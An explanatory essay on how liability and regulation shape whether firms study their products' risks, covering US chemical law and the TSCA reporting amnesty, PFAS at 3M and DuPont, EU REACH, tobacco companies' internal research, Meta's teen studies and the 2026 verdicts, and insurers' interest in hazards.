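Carmakers chose to help fund the Health Effects Institute, but most makers of industrial chemicals never had a similar arrangement. For decades, American law let them sell a chemical without testing it. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) argued that the law also made it safer for companies not to know their products' risks.

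To win in an American court, victims of latent harm need animal tests or studies of exposed people to show that a product more likely than not caused the harm. They can rarely pay for such research, and governments test few chemicals. By 1987 the US government had run animal cancer tests on 308 of the 594 substances that its agencies had nominated, and each test took six to eight years. The manufacturer could do the research, but a bad result would give plaintiffs the evidence they lack, and courts do not reliably grant immunity to firms that test well, even when the result is good.

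Some gaps in knowledge are nobody's fault. To show with 95 percent confidence that a substance causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, a laboratory would have to feed it to three million animals and compare them with three million others. Wagner distinguishes such gaps from "preventable" uncertainty, which a few standard laboratory tests would reduce. She criticizes courts for making plaintiffs responsible for both.

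Wagner also objects to Shavell's result that strict liability leads firms to learn the right amount about their risks, because the result assumes plaintiffs can get their evidence from sources other than the firm. The objection matters less for injuries that appear at once, or for a rare disease that doctors can trace to one substance, because plaintiffs can then prove the cause more easily.

In her 2004 article, Wagner extended the argument from courts to regulators. The EPA generally needs evidence of risk before it can restrict a chemical, so a firm with no data gives the agency little to act on. A firm that voluntarily reports a bad result may face fines, new restrictions or a demand for more tests.

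Her 1997 article also lists other causes. Customers assume that products are safe and don't pay more for tested ones. A study of nine companies by George Eads and Peter Reuter found that firms split design work among so many departments that managers could wrongly assume someone else had checked for hazards. A company can therefore fail to learn about hazards without choosing to, so a missing test is weak evidence that it feared what the test would find.

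### How many chemicals nobody had tested

Wagner's main data come from a 1984 study by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The council randomly sampled 675 substances from a list of 65,725 and looked for toxicity tests on each. The percentages in the table are the council's estimates for the whole list. A partial assessment means there was enough information to judge some of a substance's health hazards.

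| Type of substance | Number on the list | At least a partial assessment possible | No toxicity information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their other ingredients | 1,815 | 36% | 25% |
| Pesticides and their other ingredients | 3,350 | 34% | 38% |
| Food additives | 8,627 | 19% | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 3,410 | 16% | 56% |
| Other chemicals, at least 1 million pounds a year | 12,860 | 11% | 78% |
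| Other chemicals, under 1 million pounds a year | 13,911 | 12% | 76% |
| Other chemicals, production unknown | 21,752 | 10% | 82% |

About 80 percent of the 48,523 chemicals in the last three rows had no toxicity information. The council judged 57 of 170 tests on the others inadequate.

Drugs and pesticides generally needed approval before sale, and firms had tested them far more often. This fits the view that firms test when the law makes them, but their makers also have to study what these products do to living things to sell them. Most cosmetic ingredients needed no approval, yet 44 percent had some toxicity information, so a legal requirement can't be the only reason firms test.

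Production volume made almost no difference to whether firms tested a chemical. If cost were the main obstacle, firms should have tested the chemicals they sold most, because large sales can more easily cover the price of a test, which for cancer in animals was $2–4 million by the mid-1990s. But large sales also mean more people who might sue, which would offset this advantage if firms feared the results.

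Later counts found a smaller gap for the most widely used chemicals. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (Lin 2010) reports that in 1998 the EPA looked for public data on about 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year. It found none for nearly half of them and a full set of basic tests for 7 percent. The chemical makers' trade association put the share with full basic data at 47 percent. Part of the difference may come from tests that companies had done but not published.

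The EPA then asked companies to volunteer basic data on these chemicals, and said it could require tests on any that no company agreed to cover. The programme produced more information, but Lin concludes that it left significant gaps, and that the 80,000 or so chemicals sold in smaller amounts remained even less studied.

### The American law before 2016

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976. When the EPA began reviewing new chemicals in 1979, about 62,000 chemicals were already on the market, according to Congress's auditing agency (GAO, 1994). The law let companies keep selling them without new tests.

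For a new chemical, a company had to give the EPA 90 days' notice, describe the chemical's structure and intended uses, and hand over any test results it had, but it did not have to do any testing. A 1983 study that Wagner cites found information on long-term safety in only about 17 percent of these notices. When a notice had no test results, the EPA usually judged the chemical by its resemblance to known poisons.

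The EPA could demand tests only after finding that existing data were insufficient and that the chemical either might pose an unreasonable risk or would reach the environment or people in large amounts. By 1989 it had received complete test data on six chemicals. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) found that the law's standards for restricting a chemical were so high that they discouraged the agency from regulating. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) found that the EPA's reviews gave only "limited assurance" of catching risks before a new chemical went on sale.

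Section 8(e) of the act requires any company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical to report information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk. According to EPA's *Basic Information*, the company must report within 30 days, and preliminary results can be enough. But EPA's *Reporting Requirements* exempts a company that no longer handles the chemical, so a firm that withdraws a product and then learns that it was dangerous does not have to report the danger.

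Makers of existing chemicals had to report bad results but usually did not have to test for them. Economic models predict strategic ignorance under this combination of rules. For new chemicals, knowing about risks may have hurt companies less than Wagner's argument implies. By the mid-1990s, the EPA had restricted only about 10 percent of the new chemicals that companies had notified it about, mostly through rules on labels, workplaces or use.

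### The reporting amnesty

Around 1990, several enforcement cases led the EPA to suspect that companies were keeping reportable studies in their files. Some companies had found serious effects in animals but discounted them after weighing other evidence. The EPA held that companies should report such results first and argue about them later. Some companies replied that the EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, and that its very large fines discouraged them from searching old files.

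The EPA denied changing its interpretation but offered lower fines. Under its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), a company agreed to search its files, give up its right to a hearing, and pay $15,000 for each unreported study of effects in people and $6,000 for each unreported study of any other kind, up to a total of $1 million. The EPA could still impose the ordinary penalty for any study the company wrongly left out. The agreement settled only claims under the reporting duty, so it did not protect companies from lawsuits by people who had been hurt.

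The discount was large. In a later case against Hewlett-Packard, an audit uncovered nine unreported findings of substantial risk. EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* estimates that each would have led to a million-dollar case without the settlement that capped the company's liability.

The cap also encouraged companies to report generously. A company with only animal studies would reach the $1 million cap at its 167th study and pay nothing for any after that. Leaving out a doubtful study saved at most $6,000 and risked a much larger fine.

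EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* (2014) records that 123 companies took part in the amnesty and sent in about 10,500 submissions. The agency first planned to finish in October 1991, then extended the deadline to February 1992, but didn't close the programme until May 1996. It announced the settlements that October. The EPA received 19,250 initial reports in all from 1977 to November 2013, so the amnesty brought in more reports than the ordinary duty did in almost 37 years (roughly 8,750).

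This is strong evidence that companies had not been reporting what they knew. It doesn't show that they had hidden 10,500 serious dangers, because companies probably sent some borderline studies to be safe. The number also complicates Wagner's account, because these companies had evidently done a great deal of testing. Many had chosen to learn about the risks and keep quiet, which is cheaper for a firm that expects nobody to find out.

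Companies sent more reports after enforcement became stricter, although reports should have become rarer if it had frightened companies away from research. Outside the amnesty, they sent about 200 reports a year on average until September 2006, and about 380 a year over the next seven years. Better compliance could explain this rise even if companies were doing less research, and new European rules were forcing them to test more at the time. Still, there is no sign in these figures that the duty to report made companies stop testing.

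Reporting sometimes led to more research. Many companies told the EPA that they had responded to the data they reported by warning workers, changing labels, stopping production or starting further toxicity studies. The agency has an interest in describing its programme as a success, and it doesn't count how many companies took each step.

### What 3M and DuPont knew about PFAS

PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals that resist heat, water and grease, and hardly break down in nature. The American company 3M made two of the best known, PFOS and PFOA. It used PFOS in stain repellents and sold PFOA to DuPont for making Teflon.

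In 1975 two university scientists told 3M that they had found a fluorine compound in blood from American blood banks, and asked whether its products could be the source. 3M then tested its workers and found much higher levels in their blood. In 1978 it gave the chemicals to monkeys, and animals on high doses died.

In 1981 3M told DuPont that PFOA seemed to cause eye defects in unborn rats. Scientists later blamed the apparent defects on how the laboratory had cut the tissue. Meanwhile DuPont had tested the blood of women who worked at its West Virginia plant and found that PFOA had passed from a mother to her baby. In 1984 it found the chemical in tap water from nearby communities. The EPA received these results in 2001, not from DuPont but from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained the company's files while suing it for a local farmer.

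3M reported in 1998 that PFOS was in the blood of the general population, and two years later announced it would stop making the chemical. It also gave the EPA many older studies.

DuPont and 3M both settled with the agency over late or missing reports. DuPont agreed in 2005 to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability. The total was less than 1 percent of its profit that year. 3M paid about $1.5 million in 2006 for 244 violations, most of which it had disclosed itself. That was roughly $6,200 per violation, close to the penalty for an animal study under the amnesty.

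Later claims for the damage itself cost far more. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 injury claims. In 2023 3M agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion over many years, and DuPont, Chemours and another successor company agreed to pay them $1.185 billion. The companies did not admit liability in these settlements either.

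The two companies studied PFAS in workers, animals and drinking water for decades, and 3M started before the reporting duty took effect in 1977. A question from outsiders and concern about exposed workers are better explanations for why this research began than the threat of regulation. The law failed at the reporting stage, because for more than twenty years the likely penalty for not reporting was small and restricting a profitable product would have cost a lot.

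### What the 2016 reform changed

In 2016 Congress amended the core provisions of the Toxic Substances Control Act for the first time. The EPA can now order a company to run tests without first writing a rule, if the agency needs the results to review a new chemical or evaluate the risk of an existing one. The EPA must also reach a decision on every new chemical before a company may sell it. Under the old law, the company could sell the chemical if the EPA did nothing within the review period.

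Missing data can now delay a new chemical or lead the EPA to restrict it, so not knowing a chemical's risks protects its maker less than it did when Wagner wrote. But companies have no general duty to test the tens of thousands of older chemicals, and can wait until the agency selects their product. The EPA has divided PFAS into categories and planned to order its first tests on chemicals from more than 20 of them. Testing by category is more manageable, but officials must assume that one chemical's results are a fair guide to others in its category.

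Companies must still report substantial risks, but their reports don't always lead to immediate action, and they can't give early warning while they wait in a queue. In October 2025 the EPA (2025) announced that it had cleared a backlog of over 3,000 such reports and passed more than 900 of them to other parts of the agency.

### The European Union's REACH law

The European Union took the opposite approach with REACH, a regulation on chemicals that took effect in 2007. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with safety data, and may not sell it otherwise. The rule covers both old and new chemicals, although companies had until 2018 to finish registering the old ones.

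The amount of data required depends on the tonnage. At one tonne a company needs only basic information and a few laboratory tests. Above 100 tonnes the standard requirements include a 90-day animal study and a study of effects on unborn young, and above 1,000 tonnes the authorities may ask for a cancer study. Companies that sell the same substance must share data from animal tests and divide the cost, which addresses the problem Wagner raised, that competitors can use a firm's results for free.

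By the 2018 deadline, companies had filed nearly 90,000 registrations covering 21,551 substances. No American programme has collected basic data on so many industrial chemicals. Planners had expected about 30,000. Companies may have dropped some products rather than pay for the data, but the forecast may also have been too high.

In its early checks, the European Chemicals Agency found that about two thirds of the registration files it examined lacked some required information. It chose many of those files because they looked weak, so the figure overstates the problem across all registrations. A common fault was predicting a substance's effects from tests on a similar one without showing that the comparison was sound. The law originally required the agency to check 5 percent of registrations, and in 2020 the EU raised the share to 20 percent.

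Companies responded as Figueroa and colleagues' model suggests, by producing data when they would otherwise lose access to the market, but many spent as little on it as the checks allowed. The standard list of tests only partly covers damage to the developing brain and disruption of hormones, and a company can meet the requirements without studying these effects further. The law also exempts most polymers, including some PFAS, from registration.

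### Making failure to test a legal wrong

American legal scholars have proposed using the courts to get some of the same data without a new statute. Lin would treat the failure to test a chemical as a public nuisance, a traditional legal claim against conduct, such as blocking a road, that interferes with a public right. Nobody would have to prove an injury, because the wrong would be leaving people exposed to a substance whose danger neither they nor the government could judge. The court would order the company to test it. Lin accepts that a law requiring comprehensive tests is another option, but expects strong political resistance to it.

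The proposal depends on whether ignorance is itself a harm. Many untested chemicals will turn out to be harmless, as Lin acknowledges. A judge would also have to decide, without a regulator's staff, how much testing is enough. Courts may be reluctant to extend nuisance law to products. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply it to the marketing of opioids and overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson.

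Lahav's *The Knowledge Remedy* (2020) considers existing lawsuits in which plaintiffs need studies they can't afford, while the defendant often gains by not doing them or by limiting what the studies can find. Lahav proposes that when a court finds misconduct by the defendant, it should order the company to fund research into the risk. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2023) builds on this idea by arguing for liability rules that make companies disclose what they know and rigorously investigate what they have deliberately left unknown.

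Schachtman Law's *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal* (2020), a critique by a lawyer who has defended companies in such cases, rejects Lahav's premises. It questions how Lahav can know that a product injured the plaintiffs if nobody can prove it. This is a stronger objection to paying damages without proof than to ordering research, since studies are done because nobody knows the answer.

The critique also disputes that plaintiffs can't pay for research. Their lawyers and supporters have funded studies, often secretly, on products including asbestos, breast implants and the anti-nausea drug Zofran. Some research is also cheap, because Denmark, Sweden and the US Department of Veterans Affairs keep health databases in which scientists can compare people who were exposed to a product with people who were not. This works well for drugs and implants, because medical records show who received them.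 Few records show who drank water containing a particular industrial chemical, so cost remains a serious obstacle for the products that Wagner and Lin have in mind. Secret funding by plaintiffs' lawyers also raises the same doubts about bias as secret funding by manufacturers.

Lahav also worries that the time limit for a lawsuit may run out before scientists finish a study. Schachtman Law suggests a smaller remedy. Plaintiffs could formally ask a manufacturer whether it believes its product causes a certain disease. A manufacturer that answered no could not later argue that people injured before it answered had sued too late, even if it had answered truthfully because it had never studied the question.

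The PFAS litigation included something close to Lahav's remedy, though by agreement rather than court order. In a settlement that a court approved in 2005, DuPont agreed to fund a panel of three independent epidemiologists to study people who had drunk contaminated water near its West Virginia plant. About 69,000 people gave blood samples or health information. If the panel found a probable link between PFOA and a disease, DuPont could not dispute in those residents' lawsuits that PFOA could cause it. If the panel found no probable link, the residents could not sue over that disease.

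The panel took about seven years. It found probable links to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer, but no probable link to most of the more than 50 conditions it considered. The results bound both sides, and neither side controlled them. But the six links led to the injury claims that DuPont and Chemours settled in 2017, so other companies have good reason to refuse such an agreement.

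A court order would remove that choice, but in Lahav's version a court must first find misconduct. The residents had DuPont's own test results to support their case. Plaintiffs would have much less evidence against a company that never ran a test, so the remedy may be easier to use against firms that hid their findings than against firms that avoided producing any.

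## Internal studies as evidence in court

DuPont's neighbours in West Virginia had a strong case partly because the company had tested their water and kept the results. Any firm that studies its own products takes a similar risk, because a study done for ordinary business reasons can become the best evidence against the firm years later. Managers who expect this may change what they ask their researchers to do.

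### From the researcher's desk to the jury

Most internal studies begin without a lawyer's involvement, when a product team wants to know why customers leave or a safety team wants to know how often something goes wrong. Staff researchers then run a survey or an experiment. In 2021, for example, Instagram asked users about bad experiences in the previous seven days. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Instagram's owner, Meta, told a Senate committee in 2023 that about one in eight users aged 13 to 15 had reported receiving unwanted sexual advances during that week.

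Lawyers tend to get involved when a result looks bad, when somebody sues, or when a researcher wants to publish, but they can shield less from disclosure than managers may hope. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege covers what employees tell a company's lawyers but not the underlying facts. A survey that the product team would have run anyway doesn't usually become privileged just because a lawyer received a copy. A study that lawyers commission to prepare for a lawsuit has much better protection, unless the company was using its lawyers to further a crime or fraud.

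Once a lawsuit begins, the company must keep the relevant documents, and its opponent can use discovery to obtain drafts, researchers' messages about the results, and emails in which managers turned down a proposed fix. The replies to a study often hurt the company more than the study itself. American rules against hearsay rarely keep these documents out of evidence, because courts treat what employees write about their work as the company's statement when an opponent uses it.

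Jurors can treat an internal study as evidence that the product causes harm, but it often matters more as evidence of what managers knew. In a negligence case, it helps show that managers could have foreseen the injury. In a consumer protection case, the state can compare it with what the company told the public. It can also support punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct. A survey of teenagers' opinions is weak evidence that Instagram causes depression, since teenagers may be wrong about the cause, but it's good evidence that managers had been warned.

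In US federal court, plaintiffs can't prove that a company was negligent by pointing to a repair it made after an injury, partly because lawmakers didn't want to discourage repairs. Many courts have refused to give the same protection to a company's own investigation of what went wrong.

### Tobacco companies' own laboratories

Smokers began suing cigarette makers in the 1950s, so the industry's lawyers had decades to think about the legal risks of research. Internal research was more dangerous to the companies than the outside research they funded, which at least looked independent. A bad result from a company laboratory would be in company files under the names of company scientists.

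In a 1968 draft memo, Helmut Wakeham, the head of research at Philip Morris, referred to a gentleman's agreement in the industry against biological research, which tests smoke on living things, in the companies' own laboratories. Wakeham suspected that rivals were breaking the agreement and argued that Philip Morris should do more of this research too. The companies later disputed that the agreement existed, but in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that it had, in the US government's racketeering case against them. Wakeham's memo supports her finding, though it also suggests that the agreement didn't hold very well. R. J. Reynolds had been exposing animals to smoke at a North Carolina laboratory that staff called the Mouse House. It closed the laboratory in 1970 and dismissed more than two dozen researchers.

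Philip Morris moved its biological research abroad. In 1970 Wakeham recommended buying INBIFO, a contract laboratory in Cologne, as a place to do "some of the things which we are reluctant to do in this country". The company bought it the next year through a Swiss subsidiary. *The Whole Truth and Nothing but the Truth?* (Pascal Diethelm, Jean-Charles Rielle and Martin McKee, 2005) traced the arrangement and found that a Swedish professor, Ragnar Rylander, acted as a go-between for the two. In a handwritten note attributed to Thomas Osdene, a research director at Philip Morris, the writer wanted documents kept in Cologne and asked colleagues to send important letters to his home, where he would "act on them and destroy".

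In the 1980s, the Cologne scientists compared mainstream smoke, which the smoker inhales, with sidestream smoke, which comes off the burning end and makes up most second-hand smoke. Philip Morris did not publish the comparison. Suzaynn Schick and Stanton Glantz later analysed the reports and concluded, in *Philip Morris toxicological experiments with fresh sidestream smoke* (2005), that inhaled sidestream smoke was about four times as toxic per gram as mainstream smoke. Also in the 1980s, the company helped to found the Center for Indoor Air Research, whose executives paid for studies of how little smoke people breathed. Fear of lawsuits seems to have changed where the company did its research and who could read it more than how much research it did.

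Philip Morris's nicotine laboratory is a clearer case of work that stopped. In 1980 the company hired Victor DeNoble, a psychologist, to look for a substance that would affect the brain as nicotine does but do less harm to the heart. DeNoble and a colleague, Paul Mele, fitted rats with tubes so that pressing a lever sent nicotine into the blood. The rats pressed the lever much more for nicotine than for salt water, a standard sign that a drug may be addictive. The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted a paper on the experiments in 1983, but the company made the two scientists withdraw it.

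That August, Rose Cipollone, a smoker with lung cancer, sued Philip Morris and two other cigarette makers. Lawyers at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a firm that defended the industry, reviewed the nicotine work and judged it "ill-advised from a litigation point of view". In April 1984 Philip Morris closed the laboratory and had the animals killed. DeNoble and Mele described these events to Congress in 1994, after the company released them from their confidentiality agreements.

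Here the timing and the lawyers' advice both indicate that liability led to the closure. The effect on public knowledge was smaller than it might seem, because other scientists had published experiments in 1981 in which monkeys worked to get nicotine, and the US Surgeon General declared nicotine addictive in 1988. But DeNoble's team had also been looking for a less harmful substitute for nicotine, and the closure ended that search.

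Lawyers also tried to control research that companies already had. In 1985 J. Kendrick Wells, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, proposed removing biological studies from the files as "deadwood" and shipping them to the parent company in England. But in 1998 a Minnesota judge ordered cigarette makers to hand over about 39,000 documents they had withheld as privileged, ruling that they could not use the privilege to conceal fraud.

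### Meta's studies of teenagers

Meta, then called Facebook, started hiring social scientists more than a decade ago to study how its services affected people. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) describes this as a way for the company to show that it took the benefits and risks seriously. No American law required the studies, and the company had little to fear from courts at the time because Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

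In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published findings from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. In a 2019 slide presentation, researchers had written that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that this figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that for all 12 problems in the study except body image, more of the girls who had the problem, such as loneliness or anxiety, thought Instagram made it better than thought it made it worse.

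This was a fair correction of how people were reading the slide. But the company's researchers had written the headline for their managers, and even if a product makes things worse for only a minority of users, that minority can be a great many people.

Lawsuits also brought to light Project Mercury, a 2020 experiment in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen had people stop using Facebook for a week. Reuters reported in November 2025, from court filings, that those who stopped felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and that Meta ended the work without publishing it. One employee compared keeping the results quiet to what tobacco companies had done. Meta replied that it had ended the study because the method was flawed, since participants who already thought Facebook was bad for them may have reported feeling better for that reason.

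Participants in Project Mercury inevitably knew that they had stopped using Facebook, which is a real weakness. A larger experiment that independent economists published the same year had the same weakness. It paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found a small improvement in well-being. Publishing Project Mercury would therefore have added little to the science, but a university scientist would probably have published it anyway. The company stopped the project before Haugen's leak, so the leak can't have been the reason.

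### Allegations about Meta's lawyers

Several current and former Meta employees say the company's lawyers became much more involved in research after the leak. In 2025, the employees gave Congress documents, mostly about virtual reality headsets, and alleged that Meta had changed its rules for research on sensitive topics within weeks of the leak. They also alleged that lawyers had advised researchers either to involve counsel, so that privilege might cover the work, or to describe findings more vaguely. Jason Sattizahn, one of the researchers, testified that a manager had ordered the deletion of a recorded interview in Germany in which a boy said adults had made sexual advances to his younger brother in virtual reality.

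Meta called these allegations a false narrative built from selected examples. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division on social issues, including young people's safety.

In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold certain messages about research on teenagers. The judge applied the crime-fraud exception because there was enough evidence that lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings that could create liability. Meta said the discussions were routine legal advice and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings. This kind of ruling decides only whether the other side can see the messages, not whether the company committed fraud.

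If the allegations are right, Meta adopted most of the tobacco companies' methods, though not moving the laboratory abroad. But lawyers also have honest reasons to review research on children, such as complying with privacy law, and lawyers at large companies commonly advise against using the word "illegal" in a report. Advice against collecting evidence that young children are using a product would be much harder to defend.

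### The verdicts of March 2026

Two juries saw Meta's internal research in the same week. TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* lists executives' emails, presentations and staff studies among the evidence lawyers selected from millions of documents.

In New Mexico, the state accused Meta of deceiving consumers about how safe its platforms were for children. The jury agreed and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. Tech Policy Press' *Landmark Verdicts Could Unleash New Legal Playbook Over Social Media Harms* explains that the claim rested on state consumer protection law, so the key issue was the difference between what Meta knew and what it had told the public. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, told Vanian that the internal findings seemed to contradict the company's public image.

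Besides Meta's files, the state relied on research from Damon McCoy of New York University and the Cybersafety Research Center, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026). A company that had done no studies could still have faced much of this evidence.

The Los Angeles case was a personal injury claim by a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. She alleged that features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and constant notifications had led her to use Instagram and YouTube compulsively from childhood, causing anxiety, depression and a distorted view of her body. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* reports that her lawyers used internal documents to show that executives knew about and discussed the addictive effects on children. The jury found both companies negligent and awarded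 $3 million in compensation. Punitive damages raised the total to $6 million.

Meta and Google disagreed with the verdicts and planned to appeal. The judge in Los Angeles has since refused to overturn the verdict there, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

New Mexico won again in August, when Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had contributed substantially to a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the harm. He wrote that Meta was "not alone" in causing the mental health crisis among the state's young people. Gil (2026), in *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*, puts the company's total bill in the case at $942 million.

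### The states' trials and the settlement

Two more trials that summer dealt directly with what Meta had done with its research. Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury* reports that Tennessee's attorney general told jurors that employees had seen the results of a systematic research programme but that the public "warning never came". The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026) describes a similar opening in Oakland, California, where four states went to trial on 18 August on behalf of a larger group.

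Meta's witnesses disputed both the harm and the motive. A safety executive told the Tennessee jury that she could not rule out addiction to Instagram but had so far seen no evidence of anything beyond "problematic use", according to Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*. The executive in charge of Instagram's algorithm testified that protecting children also protected profits. If so, Meta would have had a commercial reason to study harm even without regulators or lawsuits.

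A senior data analyst gave the jury Meta's reason for not publishing its user research. After seeing what happened to the studies leaked in 2021, he thought the company should keep such research internal because it would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented" by outsiders (Law360, *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). The dispute over the body image slide partly supports his view. But a company can deal with misreading by publishing the full study, with its methods and limits, before anyone leaks a slide. Keeping everything internal makes misreading more likely, because the public first sees the work in fragments chosen by an opponent.

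Former employees talked more about what managers did with the results. Béjar testified in Oakland that Meta consistently put profit ahead of safety. A former data scientist described a proposal to turn on Instagram's take-a-break reminder by default. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* that Meta rejected the change because of its effect on core business measures, and that only about 0.2 percent of teenagers used the optional version.

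Meta settled on 26 August, about a week into the Oakland trial, and the settlement also ended the Tennessee trial. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) sets out the proposed terms, which needed a court's approval. Meta would pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years, or about $1.7 billion a year, which is less than 1 percent of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Teenagers would have a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent could lift, and Meta could not make misleading statements about its safety features.

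Three of the terms affect research:

- An independent auditor could see raw data, internal documents and communications, according to Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*.
- The public would get summaries of the auditor's findings. But the auditor's access covers only material that is not privileged, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) notes.
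- Meta would share data with a new independent research foundation when users consent, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement to end social media addiction*.

These terms would make it harder for Meta to keep an ordinary study quiet, but Meta would still have a reason to route sensitive studies through lawyers. None of the terms that California lists requires the company to do new studies of harm. The foundation could fill part of that gap, though its data may be unrepresentative because teenagers who agree to share their records probably differ from those who refuse.

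Private lawsuits continued after the settlement. In October, Meta settled with another teenager during a trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

### Whether the courts punished looking or hiding

One reading of these cases is that Meta was penalized for doing internal research. It hired more social scientists than it had to, and plaintiffs read their written findings to juries. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* describes a growing concern that companies will respond by cutting sensitive research or limiting access to data. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, expects records of internal warnings and tests to matter in lawsuits against AI companies too.

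The other reading is that Meta had to pay because of what it did after doing the research, and this fits the legal claims better. New Mexico had to show deception and K.G.M. had to show negligence, and neither could win just by proving that a study existed. If Meta had published the findings and switched on the break reminder, the same studies would have helped its defence.

The second reading explains the verdicts better, but it doesn't remove the worry about research. The company from the earlier examples expects to pay 2.4 if it never studies its product, and 15 if it looks for harm and repairs what it finds, even when the study is free. Now suppose the court never penalises the study itself. Suppose also that a company that finds harm and does nothing loses half the time, because the study helps the plaintiffs, and that punitive damages double the award to 160. With a 0.3 chance of harm,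 doing nothing after a study costs 0.3 × 0.5 × 160 = 24 on average.

The court in this example punishes only inaction, yet the company does best by not looking. It would look and repair only if the repair cost less than 8. The break reminder matters because if Meta's managers thought even a default reminder would reduce use too much, they had reason to expect that acting on other findings would be expensive too.

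Punishing deliberate ignorance as harshly as concealment would not be enough, because outsiders would still struggle to prove the harm. Better evidence from outside the companies, like the research used in New Mexico, would help more.

Another remedy is to keep safety studies out of court. Congress did something similar for American hospitals in 2005. It barred the use in most lawsuits of safety reports that hospitals send to approved organisations, but left patients' original medical records available. A similar rule for Meta would have encouraged candid research, but it would also have hidden much of the evidence that the states used to prove deception. The rule would make more sense if the company had to publish the studies' results.

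Béjar trusts regulators more than juries. In comments reported in Free Speech Center's *As juries turn against social media for harming kids, Big Tech's invincibility*, he recalled that behaviour inside Meta changed when an attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission required something of the company. He was speaking of the company's conduct in general, so his comments don't show whether it also did more research.

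### Whether Meta did less research

There is good evidence that Meta tightened control of its research after 2021, but no public count shows whether it did less research. Vanian reports a clampdown on research teams after Haugen's leak. Meta's figure of nearly 180 studies suggests that work continued, at least in virtual reality. To interpret that figure, we would need to know the number from before the leak and what the studies examined. A company could approve more studies than before while avoiding the few questions most likely to produce damaging answers.

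Even a clear fall in Meta's research on harm would be hard to interpret, because the company announced about 21,000 job cuts in late 2022 and early 2023, and this research could have shrunk along with everything else. Liability would be the more likely cause if studies of teenagers' health fell much more than research with little legal risk, such as studies of which features people like. Meta has the records to make that comparison, and plaintiffs may already have some of them.

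The Los Angeles verdict doesn't show whether juries penalize companies for keeping fuller records either. The jury assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. Meta's fuller records may have contributed to its larger share, but so may the differences between the two products and in how K.G.M. used them.

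## Insurers and the risks they study

Meta's studies of teenagers could hurt the company in court and did little for its sales. An insurer is in nearly the opposite position, because it agrees to pay for other people's losses and must set a price before it knows how large those losses will be. Suppose that half the houses in a town cost an insurer an average of 10 a year in claims and the other half cost 30. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges everyone 20. A rival that can tell them apart offers owners of the safer houses a policy for 15, and they switch. The first insurer is left charging 20 for houses that cost it an average of 30.

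Insurers have reason to learn about hazards even when no law requires it. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* reports that American and Canadian insurers began refusing to cover asbestos workers soon after the first descriptions of asbestos disease appeared in 1918. Munich Re, a German company that insures other insurers, suggested in a 1973 booklet on floods that a warming atmosphere might increase its losses, several years before Exxon's scientists began their tanker project. Munich Re paid for flood damage whatever the cause, and rules on fuel would not have restricted the insurance it sold.

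Refusing to cover asbestos workers protected the insurers but did nothing to protect the workers. An insurer profits from knowing about a risk by setting better prices or choosing its customers, and it can often do both without publishing anything.

### Metropolitan Life's asbestos studies

In 1930 the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company (MetLife) insured more than a fifth of working people in the United States and Canada. Because its policyholders were less healthy than the general population, it had set up a welfare division in 1909 and later a laboratory to study hazards at work. Lanza, McConnell and Fehnel wrote in *Effects of the Inhalation of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs* (1935) that asbestos companies asked MetLife in 1929 whether the dust was a hazard in their plants.

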